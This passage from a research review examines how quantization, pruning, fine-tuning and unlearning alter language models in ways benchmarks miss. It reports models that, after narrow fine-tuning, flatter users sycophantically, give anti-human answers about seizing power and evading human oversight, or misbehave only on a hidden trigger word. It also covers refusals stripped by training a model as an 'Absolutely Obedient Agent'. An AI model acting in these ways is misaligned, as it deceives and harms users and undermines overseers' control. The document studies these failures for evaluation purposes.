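| | 3 bits | 70.7% | 95% | 63.3% | +60% |

At 3 bits, the small model lost one point on the general tests, but its correct answers on the competition's 30 problems fell from 23 to 8. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, though differences of a few points on the other tests mean little because each had only 100 questions. At 4 bits, both models mostly kept their accuracy.

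Longer reasoning can cancel the time saved by quantization. On one set of reasoning problems, a 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original took 285, although the 4-bit model produces each token faster. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that 3-bit GPTQ lowered a model's GSM8K score only from 91.1% to 90.1%, but lowered its competition score from 45.6% to 30.0%. With 4-bit GPTQ, neither score changed.

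Below 3 bits, simple rounding destroys a model's ability to write useful answers, so developers retrain it to imitate the original. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with three small Qwen models in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. On average, the retrained models kept 86% of the original score on multiple-choice tests. They kept less on tasks with longer answers: 56% to 59% at about 130 tokens, 27% at about 410 and 16% at about 3,200. On the mathematics problems with answers of about 410 tokens, 70% of one retrained model's answers ended in repetition, compared with 12% for the original.

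The 86% overstates how much the retrained models kept on multiple choice. Before retraining, the same models got nothing right on any of the five tests that required writing, yet they scored about 35% on multiple choice, presumably by guessing. Measured from that baseline, the retrained models kept only about 60% of the original's advantage, much the same as on the 130-token tasks. Even with this correction, the fall for longer answers is still steep.

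Removing layers does similar damage. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that the MMLU score of Qwen3-8B declined slowly as they removed layers, but its competition mathematics score was close to zero once 10% were gone. With just one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still largely benefited from longer reasoning, but an older 7-billion-weight model got stuck rechecking the same cases. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered only part of the loss.

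Accumulated mistakes explain only part of the loss. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing certain single layers made models much worse at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though the test checked only the first token of the answer and so left no room for mistakes to build up. Other layers mattered for closing brackets in computer code. Summaries of news articles stayed about as good unless the model's writing broke down. After the researchers removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and retrained it on the original's answers, the model kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63.4% of its performance on tasks that required writing. Even with retraining specifically on GSM8K problems, it reached only 51.5%, against 79.3% for the original.

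### Unfamiliar questions, confidence and other languages

Developers tend to test a compressed model on the kind of material it was built for. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, November 2026) measured how much such tests can miss, using Laya, a 421-million-weight model that gives a probability to each of several named options instead of writing text, for example when sorting support tickets. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on new items of the kinds it was trained on. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, it changed 171 decisions, or 21.4%. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only half a point.

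Rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes changed no decisions, so the changes came from the rounding. But Laya got only 37% of the benchmark questions right, and many of the 171 changes were probably one guess replacing another, so they provide little evidence about lost knowledge. They do show that a low rate of change on familiar material does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

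Khan and Tiwari also found a change that neither accuracy nor flips would show. Deleting the last six of Laya's 28 layers changed only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of items. But its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%, mostly because it became far less confident. A company that sent every decision below 80% confidence to a human would then have many more to review. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number brought the error down to 3.6%, but a developer would first have to know about the problem.

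English benchmarks can miss losses in other languages. When Thomas (2026) used GPTQ to quantize models with fewer than 4 billion weights to 3 bits, perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English (*Language-Conditional Dequantization*). One possible cause, mentioned in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), is that methods such as GPTQ decide how to round weights using sample text that is mostly English.

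### When "near-lossless" is a fair description

The developers' claims are mostly sound for large models at 8 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of quantized Llama 3.1 models. Any accuracy loss from an 8-bit floating-point format was too small to distinguish from noise. 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, and 4-bit weights often did about as well as 8-bit ones. Newer models show the same pattern. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 32-billion-weight model averaged 89.6% at 8 bits and 89.5% at 16. At 4 bits, the larger models lost about a point or less, while the two smallest lost 5 to 7 points in one common format.

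The number of bits alone doesn't predict how much quantization will change a model. When Khan and Tiwari applied a standard 8-bit method to Laya, 30% of its decisions changed and its accuracy fell from 87% to about 67%. Keeping one type of layer at full precision reduced the changed decisions to 2.9%. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the original failure. An unlearned model needs a separate check after quantization, even if its scores hold, because quantization can bring back the knowledge that unlearning suppressed.

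At 4 bits, average scores still look good, but the losses are uneven. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.76 points from 8 bits across eleven tasks, with the largest drops, about 2.5 points each, on the two mathematics tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the damage from failed quantization recipes showed mostly in multi-step coding tasks and much less in single questions. *K2-Horizon* warns that its short tests do not establish accuracy on very long inputs.

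Defenders of compression can also argue that most flips don't matter, because they fall on questions where the original model was nearly undecided. Kübler and colleagues' repeated runs support this. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) also supports it in a study of reward models, which score answers to help train other models. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of reversed preferences were close calls, where the original margin was less than twice the typical quantization noise. General language models acting as judges were less predictable. One 4-bit judge reversed 37.6% of its choices, compared with the 23.6% predicted by the noise model, and judges reversed some choices that had not been close.

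The near-tie argument is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions, since a nearly undecided answer was unreliable anyway. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may also be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the job. But accuracy is not enough when people depend on particular decisions staying the same. One 4-bit reward model reversed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points. If a bank's loan-screening model reversed decisions at that rate, about 27 in every 1,000 applicants would get a different result, and the model's measured accuracy would barely change.

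## What does fine-tuning change that capability benchmarks do not show?

Unlike compression, fine-tuning is meant to change how a model behaves. Afterwards, developers mostly test the model's abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. These tests don't cover its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways. For example, a model that can identify the flaws in a business plan may still tell the owner that the plan is brilliant.

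### Training on insecure code

The best-known change of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it. As intended, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had the ordinary GPT-4o grade the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. In some, the model claimed that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

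Models trained on secure code did not behave like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The team therefore suspects that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without the broad misbehaviour, while the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests. A model could therefore pass a standard refusal test and still give malicious advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

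The largest recent study measured capability alongside behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment. Their capability score averages school science questions (ARC), GSM8K and a test of following instructions. To measure eight kinds of bad behaviour they used 3,202 questions, leaving out those on the same subject as the training data. One kind was "anti-human" answers, for example to questions about acquiring power or avoiding human oversight. Before fine-tuning, at most 0.6% of any model's answers to these questions were anti-human. These are the averages afterwards:

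| Model | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) | Anti-human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 35% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 24% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0% |

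Three of the models scored slightly higher on capability after fine-tuning, but about a quarter of their coherent answers to these questions had become anti-human. Qwen3-8B's capability score rose by a point even though the share of its free-form answers that made sense fell by 26.5 points.

These figures come from training on deliberately bad data, because the team chose the most blatant version of each dataset. The team also trained each combination only once. It fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Qwen3.8-27B may have done well because LoRA left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

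Even a test written for emergent misalignment can miss it. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code, the three capability scores fell by only 0.4, 2.6 and 0.6 points on average, and the rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions was 0%. But the models gave more discriminatory answers on a longer test, a shift of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. The shift is calculated as (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before), where r is the rate of bad answers. Betley and colleagues found that some models seemed fine until the team asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appears in the prompt, and a tester who doesn't know the word would probably see nothing wrong.

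Estimates of how common emergent misalignment is vary a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, measured on questions outside those subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and more of it in larger ones. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The studies also disagree about whether stopping training early is an adequate remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided most of the harm and kept over 90% of the task performance. Betley's team tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be enough.

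### Harmless training and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training can undo this. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The model's safety score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%.

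Those examples were hardly innocent, since they taught obedience. Ordinary training data has a smaller and less consistent effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests before and after. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, judged the responses. Some of the results, for the version of each model with the best accuracy on its task, were:

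| Model | Training data | Task accuracy | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 8B | Science, with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen 4B | GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B | ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 8B | ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

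The GSM8K and science datasets teach a model to write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning on either one raised task accuracy by at least 15 points for all four models. The harm rate rose in four of the eight cases, by at most 1.8 points, and fell in the other four. The accuracy gain would not have helped a developer guess whether the harm rate had risen or fallen.

Harm was usually worst after the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, for reasons the team could not explain. This complicates the advice to stop training early, because a developer who did so to avoid emergent misalignment might stop when the model's refusals were weakest.

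### When a broken answer counts as a harmful one

The much worse safety results for ARC in the table are mostly a measurement error. The correct answers in ARC are single letters, and after training on them the Qwen models often replied to other questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. The
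models had become less able to answer in sentences, even though their accuracy on ARC went up. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the perplexity of the responses with a separate language model, because incoherent text usually has high perplexity.

Even when a model's responses are coherent, its measured safety can depend on which questions the testers choose. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B gave far fewer harmful responses than the original model on one set of unsafe requests, SORRY-Bench, and more on another, BeaverTails-Intent, with Llama Guard as the judge for both. It also matters whether testers count harmful responses or failures to refuse, since a model can respond safely to a dangerous request without refusing it. As Llama 1B was trained on a set of general instructions, it gave harmful responses less often but complied more often.

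The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of responses in several ways, changing only the judge and whether borderline scores counted as misaligned, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama on two odd but harmless datasets. Judges rated 5.9% of coherent responses as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice would therefore be weak evidence that the bad advice was responsible.

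Lost ability can look like misalignment, even when the answer is fluent. Domingues and colleagues score hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination by comparing the model's answer with a reference. If fine-tuning makes a model forget a fact, the model may give a wrong answer that counts as a hallucination, or give in when a user insists on something false. The team therefore flags a result as doubtful when misalignment rises and capability falls by more than 5 points. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B both met this criterion. Ministral also had the largest overall rise in bad behaviour, so part of that rise may come from lost ability.

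For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team could train a control model on the same prompts with good answers. On the four behaviours scored against a reference, the average shift was 0.26 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.02 for the controls. Capability fell by 1.4 points in the models trained on bad answers and rose by 0.1 in the controls. Across all the fine-tuned models, changes in capability correlated only weakly with changes in these behaviours (−0.04 to −0.27). So lost ability probably explains only a small part of the misbehaviour. The controls are better evidence for this than the 5-point rule, which can't detect losses that are cancelled out by gains.

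Misbehaviour can also look like lost ability. Training on misaligned answers to mathematics questions lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 22.6 points. GSM8K alone cannot show whether the models became worse at arithmetic or learned to give wrong answers to problems they could still solve. Domingues and colleagues left this score out of their capability average, as they did with any ability test on the same subject as the training data.

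### Abilities that only seem lost

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often covers up an ability without removing it. They trained small models to count the letter "a" in strings of letters, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the new training data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could count the "a"s as before and add one. They called this kind of thin addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

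A model fine-tuned on such data did badly when the team asked it to count "a"s again, but removing just 5 to 15 of its neurons brought much of the ability back. A simple probe could still read the number of "a"s from the model's activations. The team also retrained the model on its original task, which they called reverse fine-tuning. It recovered fully in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had first learned only to count "b"s needed 4,500. Recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps if the original training had included plenty of examples of counting "b"s.

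They then tried a more realistic task, training small models to write children's stories and fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists. Several models still used twists often, so the clearest comparison involves two whose rate had dropped to 12%. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, 56% and 44% of their stories had twists, compared with 31% for a model that had not been trained on twists before. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the team classified only about 16 stories each time, so the difference between 56% and 31% would be four stories. The prediction error is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

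The wrapper account doesn't cover every case, since the probes sometimes detected less of the old ability after training with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. But the account would explain why refusals are so fragile. Refusal training is itself fine-tuning, so if it adds only a thin wrapper, later training on an unrelated task could remove that wrapper.

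In 2024, Kotha and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. A model trained heavily on summaries might summarize a French article when the user wanted a translation, even though it could still translate. If so, a clearer or less familiar prompt should bring the ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha's team for evidence that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

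Zheng and colleagues coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that doesn't come from lost knowledge. They trained the Llama model that had become completely obedient on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score returned to about 99%. This recovery alone doesn't prove that the original safety training survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach refusal from scratch.

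Their experiment with fictional people is more convincing. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained it on questions about half of the original people, and it answered about 96% of the questions about the other half correctly. The retraining data contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them.

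Palit and colleagues found that such facts can come back without retraining on old material. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, and then on facts about new people whose details resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

They explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact has a key, k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e, where μ is a part that all keys share, e is unique to the fact, and α sets how much they share. Training on new facts changes the internal representation h of each old fact at a rate of approximately

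dh/dt = −α · δ

Here δ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so all the old representations move together and the differences between them remain. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, this shift makes the model favour that half for every question, so it gets old facts wrong when their answers are in the other half. Even when accuracy on these facts was lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer first within that half for most of them.

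The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales every representation to the same length. When the common shift is large, rescaling shrinks the part of each representation that distinguishes one fact from another. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so further training reverses the shift and some of the old answers return. But training also makes small changes to the representations of individual facts, and these accumulate into real forgetting.

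A developer who tested this model during the collapse would greatly overestimate how much it had forgotten. Harmon and colleagues may have overestimated some of the losses they counted in the same way. But spontaneous recovery may be uncommon in practice. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues saw it only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. They could still restore old facts in that model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

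### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

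The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

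OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety evaluations mostly dealt with malicious users. The company therefore had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update, and says it did so because of the positive signals from users.

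Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in the tests. OpenAI doesn't make this point, but it concedes that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy and that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough.

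OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not published figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders can't tell how large a change its evaluations missed.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

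## How can auditors find damage that no test was written for?

The sycophancy tests that OpenAI planned to add guard against a repeat of the same problem, but not against problems nobody has thought of. An auditor can't write a question about everything a model knows, so researchers have looked for ways to choose which questions to ask. Most of them study unlearning, where the forget set gives them at least a starting point.

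### Why a distant retain set flatters an edit

During unlearning, developers also train the model on a retain set to preserve that material. They then test the model on the same material or on something equally remote from the target, such as most of MMLU. If the retain set is far in subject from the forget set, the model can distinguish the two by obvious cues such as vocabulary, and the test checks knowledge that was never at much risk of damage. Neither the training nor the test covers knowledge that lies between the two sets.

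Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning looks much more successful than it is because benchmarks test the material a model should forget separately from the material it should keep. They give the example of asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question doesn't clearly belong to either category, because Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a weapon. Their benchmark, BLUR, tests models on prompts that mix the two kinds of material.

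One BLUR prompt combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror with a harmless question about the name of a kingdom in a different series of novels. A model that had unlearned only Harry Potter should still be able to name the kingdom. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remained in the unlearned model's answer. Their measure is the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the overlap was 0.31 when the model got the harmless question alone and 0.14 when it got both questions. After gradient ascent on weapons knowledge, the figures were 0.23 and 0.06.

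These drops probably exaggerate the damage, because the results include no combined-question figure for the original model. In one published example, the original model explains Euler's theorem quite differently when the question follows one about norovirus than when it is asked alone, so its own overlap would have been low too.

BLUR also includes a version of MMLU that is easier to interpret, in which Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with a term from the forget set. An algebra question might offer "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, as a possible answer. The right answer stays the same, and the new option should be easy to rule out. But the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. A single term was apparently enough to trigger RMU's scrambling of activations. With the other methods, accuracy changed by less than 2 points, and in most cases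 it rose slightly.

Zephyr-7B still scored 57.8% on MMLU, close to its original score, after gradient ascent was used to remove its weapons knowledge. But when it wrote answers to harmless college-level questions, their perplexity under the original model was 108, compared with 1.4 for the original's own answers. Strings of meaningless symbols interrupted much of the text.

### Training a model to find the failures

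Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for damage more systematically. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

- It is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the answer.

The last condition separates accidental losses from intended ones.

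To find holes near the target, the team took keywords from the harmful texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them, which the team called adjacent questions. If a text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

To find holes further away, which they called latent, they trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. GPT-4o mini scored each attempt, giving 0 for an invalid question, 10 for a valid question answered with gibberish, and scores in between for other answers, with worse answers scoring higher. The question writer also earned points for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning, so it couldn't succeed by repeating one question. The team kept the questions that scored 10.

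The experiment covered four unlearning methods. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. These three were used to remove harmful advice from Mistral-7B, and RMU was used to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. GPT-4o mini then graded the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1, called "very poor" here, usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

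| Method | Very poor answers, adjacent | Very poor answers, latent | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The original models answered none of the adjacent questions very poorly, and at most 1% of the latent ones. After GAKL, the model was asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible and repeated the word "here". After LLMU, it answered a question about healthy teeth with a sentence about raw fish.

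The latent figures are not damage rates. The search against the RMU model produced 1,627 questions that scored 10. Removing invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. The model had already answered all 75 with gibberish once. When tested again, it did badly on 98.7% of them, which shows that the failures were repeatable but not how often the model would fail on an ordinary question.

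The adjacent figures are better estimates, because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at how any unlearned model answered. Between about a third and three quarters of the answers were very poor. They built the questions from keywords in the forget set, so people who use a chatbot for other things would see fewer failures.

Some of the latent questions also fit the definition of a hole only loosely, such as one about what makes the model feel most alive. The automatic filter checked only that a question was valid and that its answer wasn't in the forget set. Mistral's average grade on the latent questions was about 6 before any unlearning, so it can't have answered all of them well.

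Some of this damage did show up in the benchmarks. MT-Bench fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points for the three methods used on Mistral, which should have worried a careful developer. The damage was least visible in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 56.0% to between 57.5% and 60.7%. Those three methods had used TruthfulQA as their retain set.

RMU is a better example of hidden damage, since its general scores barely moved. Ko and colleagues provide another with a second version of LLMU, in which they trained all of Mistral's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Over three runs, MT-Bench averaged 6.62, almost the same as the original's 6.70, while more than a fifth of the adjacent answers were very poor. This result held with each of three different language models as the judge. But the average adjacent grade varied a lot from run to run, so a developer who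 unlearned a model only once might see much more or less damage.

The damage from unlearning also depends on when the developer stops. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the harmful prompts, and 0.6% of its answers about adjacent knowledge were very poor. By step 740 it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers were very poor. Even at step 400, though, the trained question writer found questions that the model answered badly.

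### Repairs that open new holes

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the LLMU model by training it on the questions it failed. When they trained it on good answers, it stopped giving very poor answers to adjacent questions, but it again gave harmful answers to 10% of the harmful prompts. A new search also found latent questions on which 65.5% of its answers were very poor. When they instead trained it to match the original model's probabilities, a new search found only 15.0% very poor answers. But 90% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful again, so this repair had mostly undone the unlearning.

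They then added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. They did this three times, running a new search after each round. The share of very poor adjacent answers fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%. The new searches kept finding latent questions with very poor answers, at rates of 87% to 95%.

Part of this instability may come from how the team built the new retain sets. To keep the size at 817 examples, they replaced 700 of the TruthfulQA questions with ones the model had failed, so each round protected different material. The latent rates also come from questions selected for failure, and such a selection will nearly always produce a high rate if it finds any failures. It would help to train the same question writer against the unedited model and count how many failures it finds for the same effort. The number of extra failures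 in the edited model would be more informative than the percentage of failures among the selected questions.

Holes can also depend on the form of an answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines models that answer questions about images. Harmful answers often give step-by-step instructions or contain phrases such as "fill A with B". The team took such patterns from the forget set and wrote requests that used them for cooking, gardening and other harmless subjects. After RMU, the 7-billion-weight model LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly, from 23.8 to 25.3, on MMVet, a general test of image understanding, but its average grade on the harmless requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47. Most unlearning methods penalize the whole harmful answer, including its ordinary sentence patterns.

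You et al. designed a method to spare these ordinary patterns from unlearning. It worked well on LLaVA, where the grade stayed at 7.07 and attempts to get harmful answers never succeeded. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it kept the quality of harmless answers, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 17% to 80%. The team suspects that the method treated Qwen's usual refusals as one of the patterns to spare and ended up weakening them.

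### Measuring the target against its neighbours

Questions can reveal only damage that shows in the model's answers. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM UNLEARNING EVALUATION WITH TRIAGE*, look for changes inside the model as well. Their framework, TRIAGE, uses forget text about the knowledge to be removed, adjacent text about harmless material from the same field, and generic text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted edit should change how the model handles the forget text much more than how it handles the other two.

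To measure the change, they estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. For a text x, let L(x) be the model's prediction error. The gradient ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ shows how much that error would change if weight θᵢ changed slightly. Squaring the gradient and averaging over all the texts in a collection C gives the weight's sensitivity:

Fᵢ(C) = average over x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²

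Statisticians call this the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. A large value means that the weight matters a lot for texts of this kind. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the values before and after unlearning and take the length of the difference between the two lists, relative to the length of the original list:

Shift(C) = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ / ‖F_before(C)‖ × 100%

The adjacency gap is Shift(forget) − Shift(adjacent). A positive gap means that the edit changed the model more for the target than for neighbouring material. TRIAGE sorts edited models into four classes by applying these rules in order:

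- No-op: every shift is below 1.5%, so the edit changed very little.
- Globally destructive: the generic shift is above 1% and at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two shifts.
- Partially localized: the forget shift is larger than the adjacent shift.
- Collateral dominant: the adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift.

They tested 12 unlearning methods on four models. These are some of the results for weapons knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy losses are relative to the original accuracy, and the adjacent questions come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects.

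| Method | Class | Shift: forget | Shift: adjacent | Shift: generic | Accuracy lost: forget | Accuracy lost: adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
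| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 55.1% | 59.0% |

Of the 12 methods, only RMU had a clearly positive gap on this model, and even it reduced the model's accuracy on adjacent questions by more than a quarter. A method's class can differ between models. RMU changed almost nothing in Qwen3-32B but was collateral dominant in Zephyr-7B.

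### Does the internal shift reveal hidden damage?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer some answers over others. The shift was 7.60 on the target and 17.82 on adjacent material, an adjacency gap of −10.22, which suggests that DPO mostly affected the wrong material. But the model lost 9.3% of its accuracy on the target and only 6.6% on adjacent questions, which suggests the opposite. Either the questions missed real damage, or the shift measures something other than damage.

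There is good evidence that the questions failed to detect some damage. The published adjacent accuracies are all multiples of 2.5% in biology and 5% in computer security, which suggests that the tests had only about 40 and 20 questions. If so, DPO's 6.6% loss is a net loss of three correct answers. Ataee and Triantafillou also report results for larger sets of adjacent questions, where the DPO model got 70 of 100 computer security questions right and the three models that unlearning had barely changed got 79 to 82.

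Perplexity provides much stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The DPO model's perplexity was about 10²⁸ times the original's on adjacent text but unchanged on Wikipedia text. The model could no longer predict ordinary writing about biology and programming, even though it could still answer most multiple-choice questions correctly. Perplexity is the clearest sign of collateral damage here, although Ataee and Triantafillou treat it only as a rough check on fluency.

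The size of the internal shift is much less informative. These are the results for computer security from the five methods that changed Llama-3.1-8B without wrecking it:

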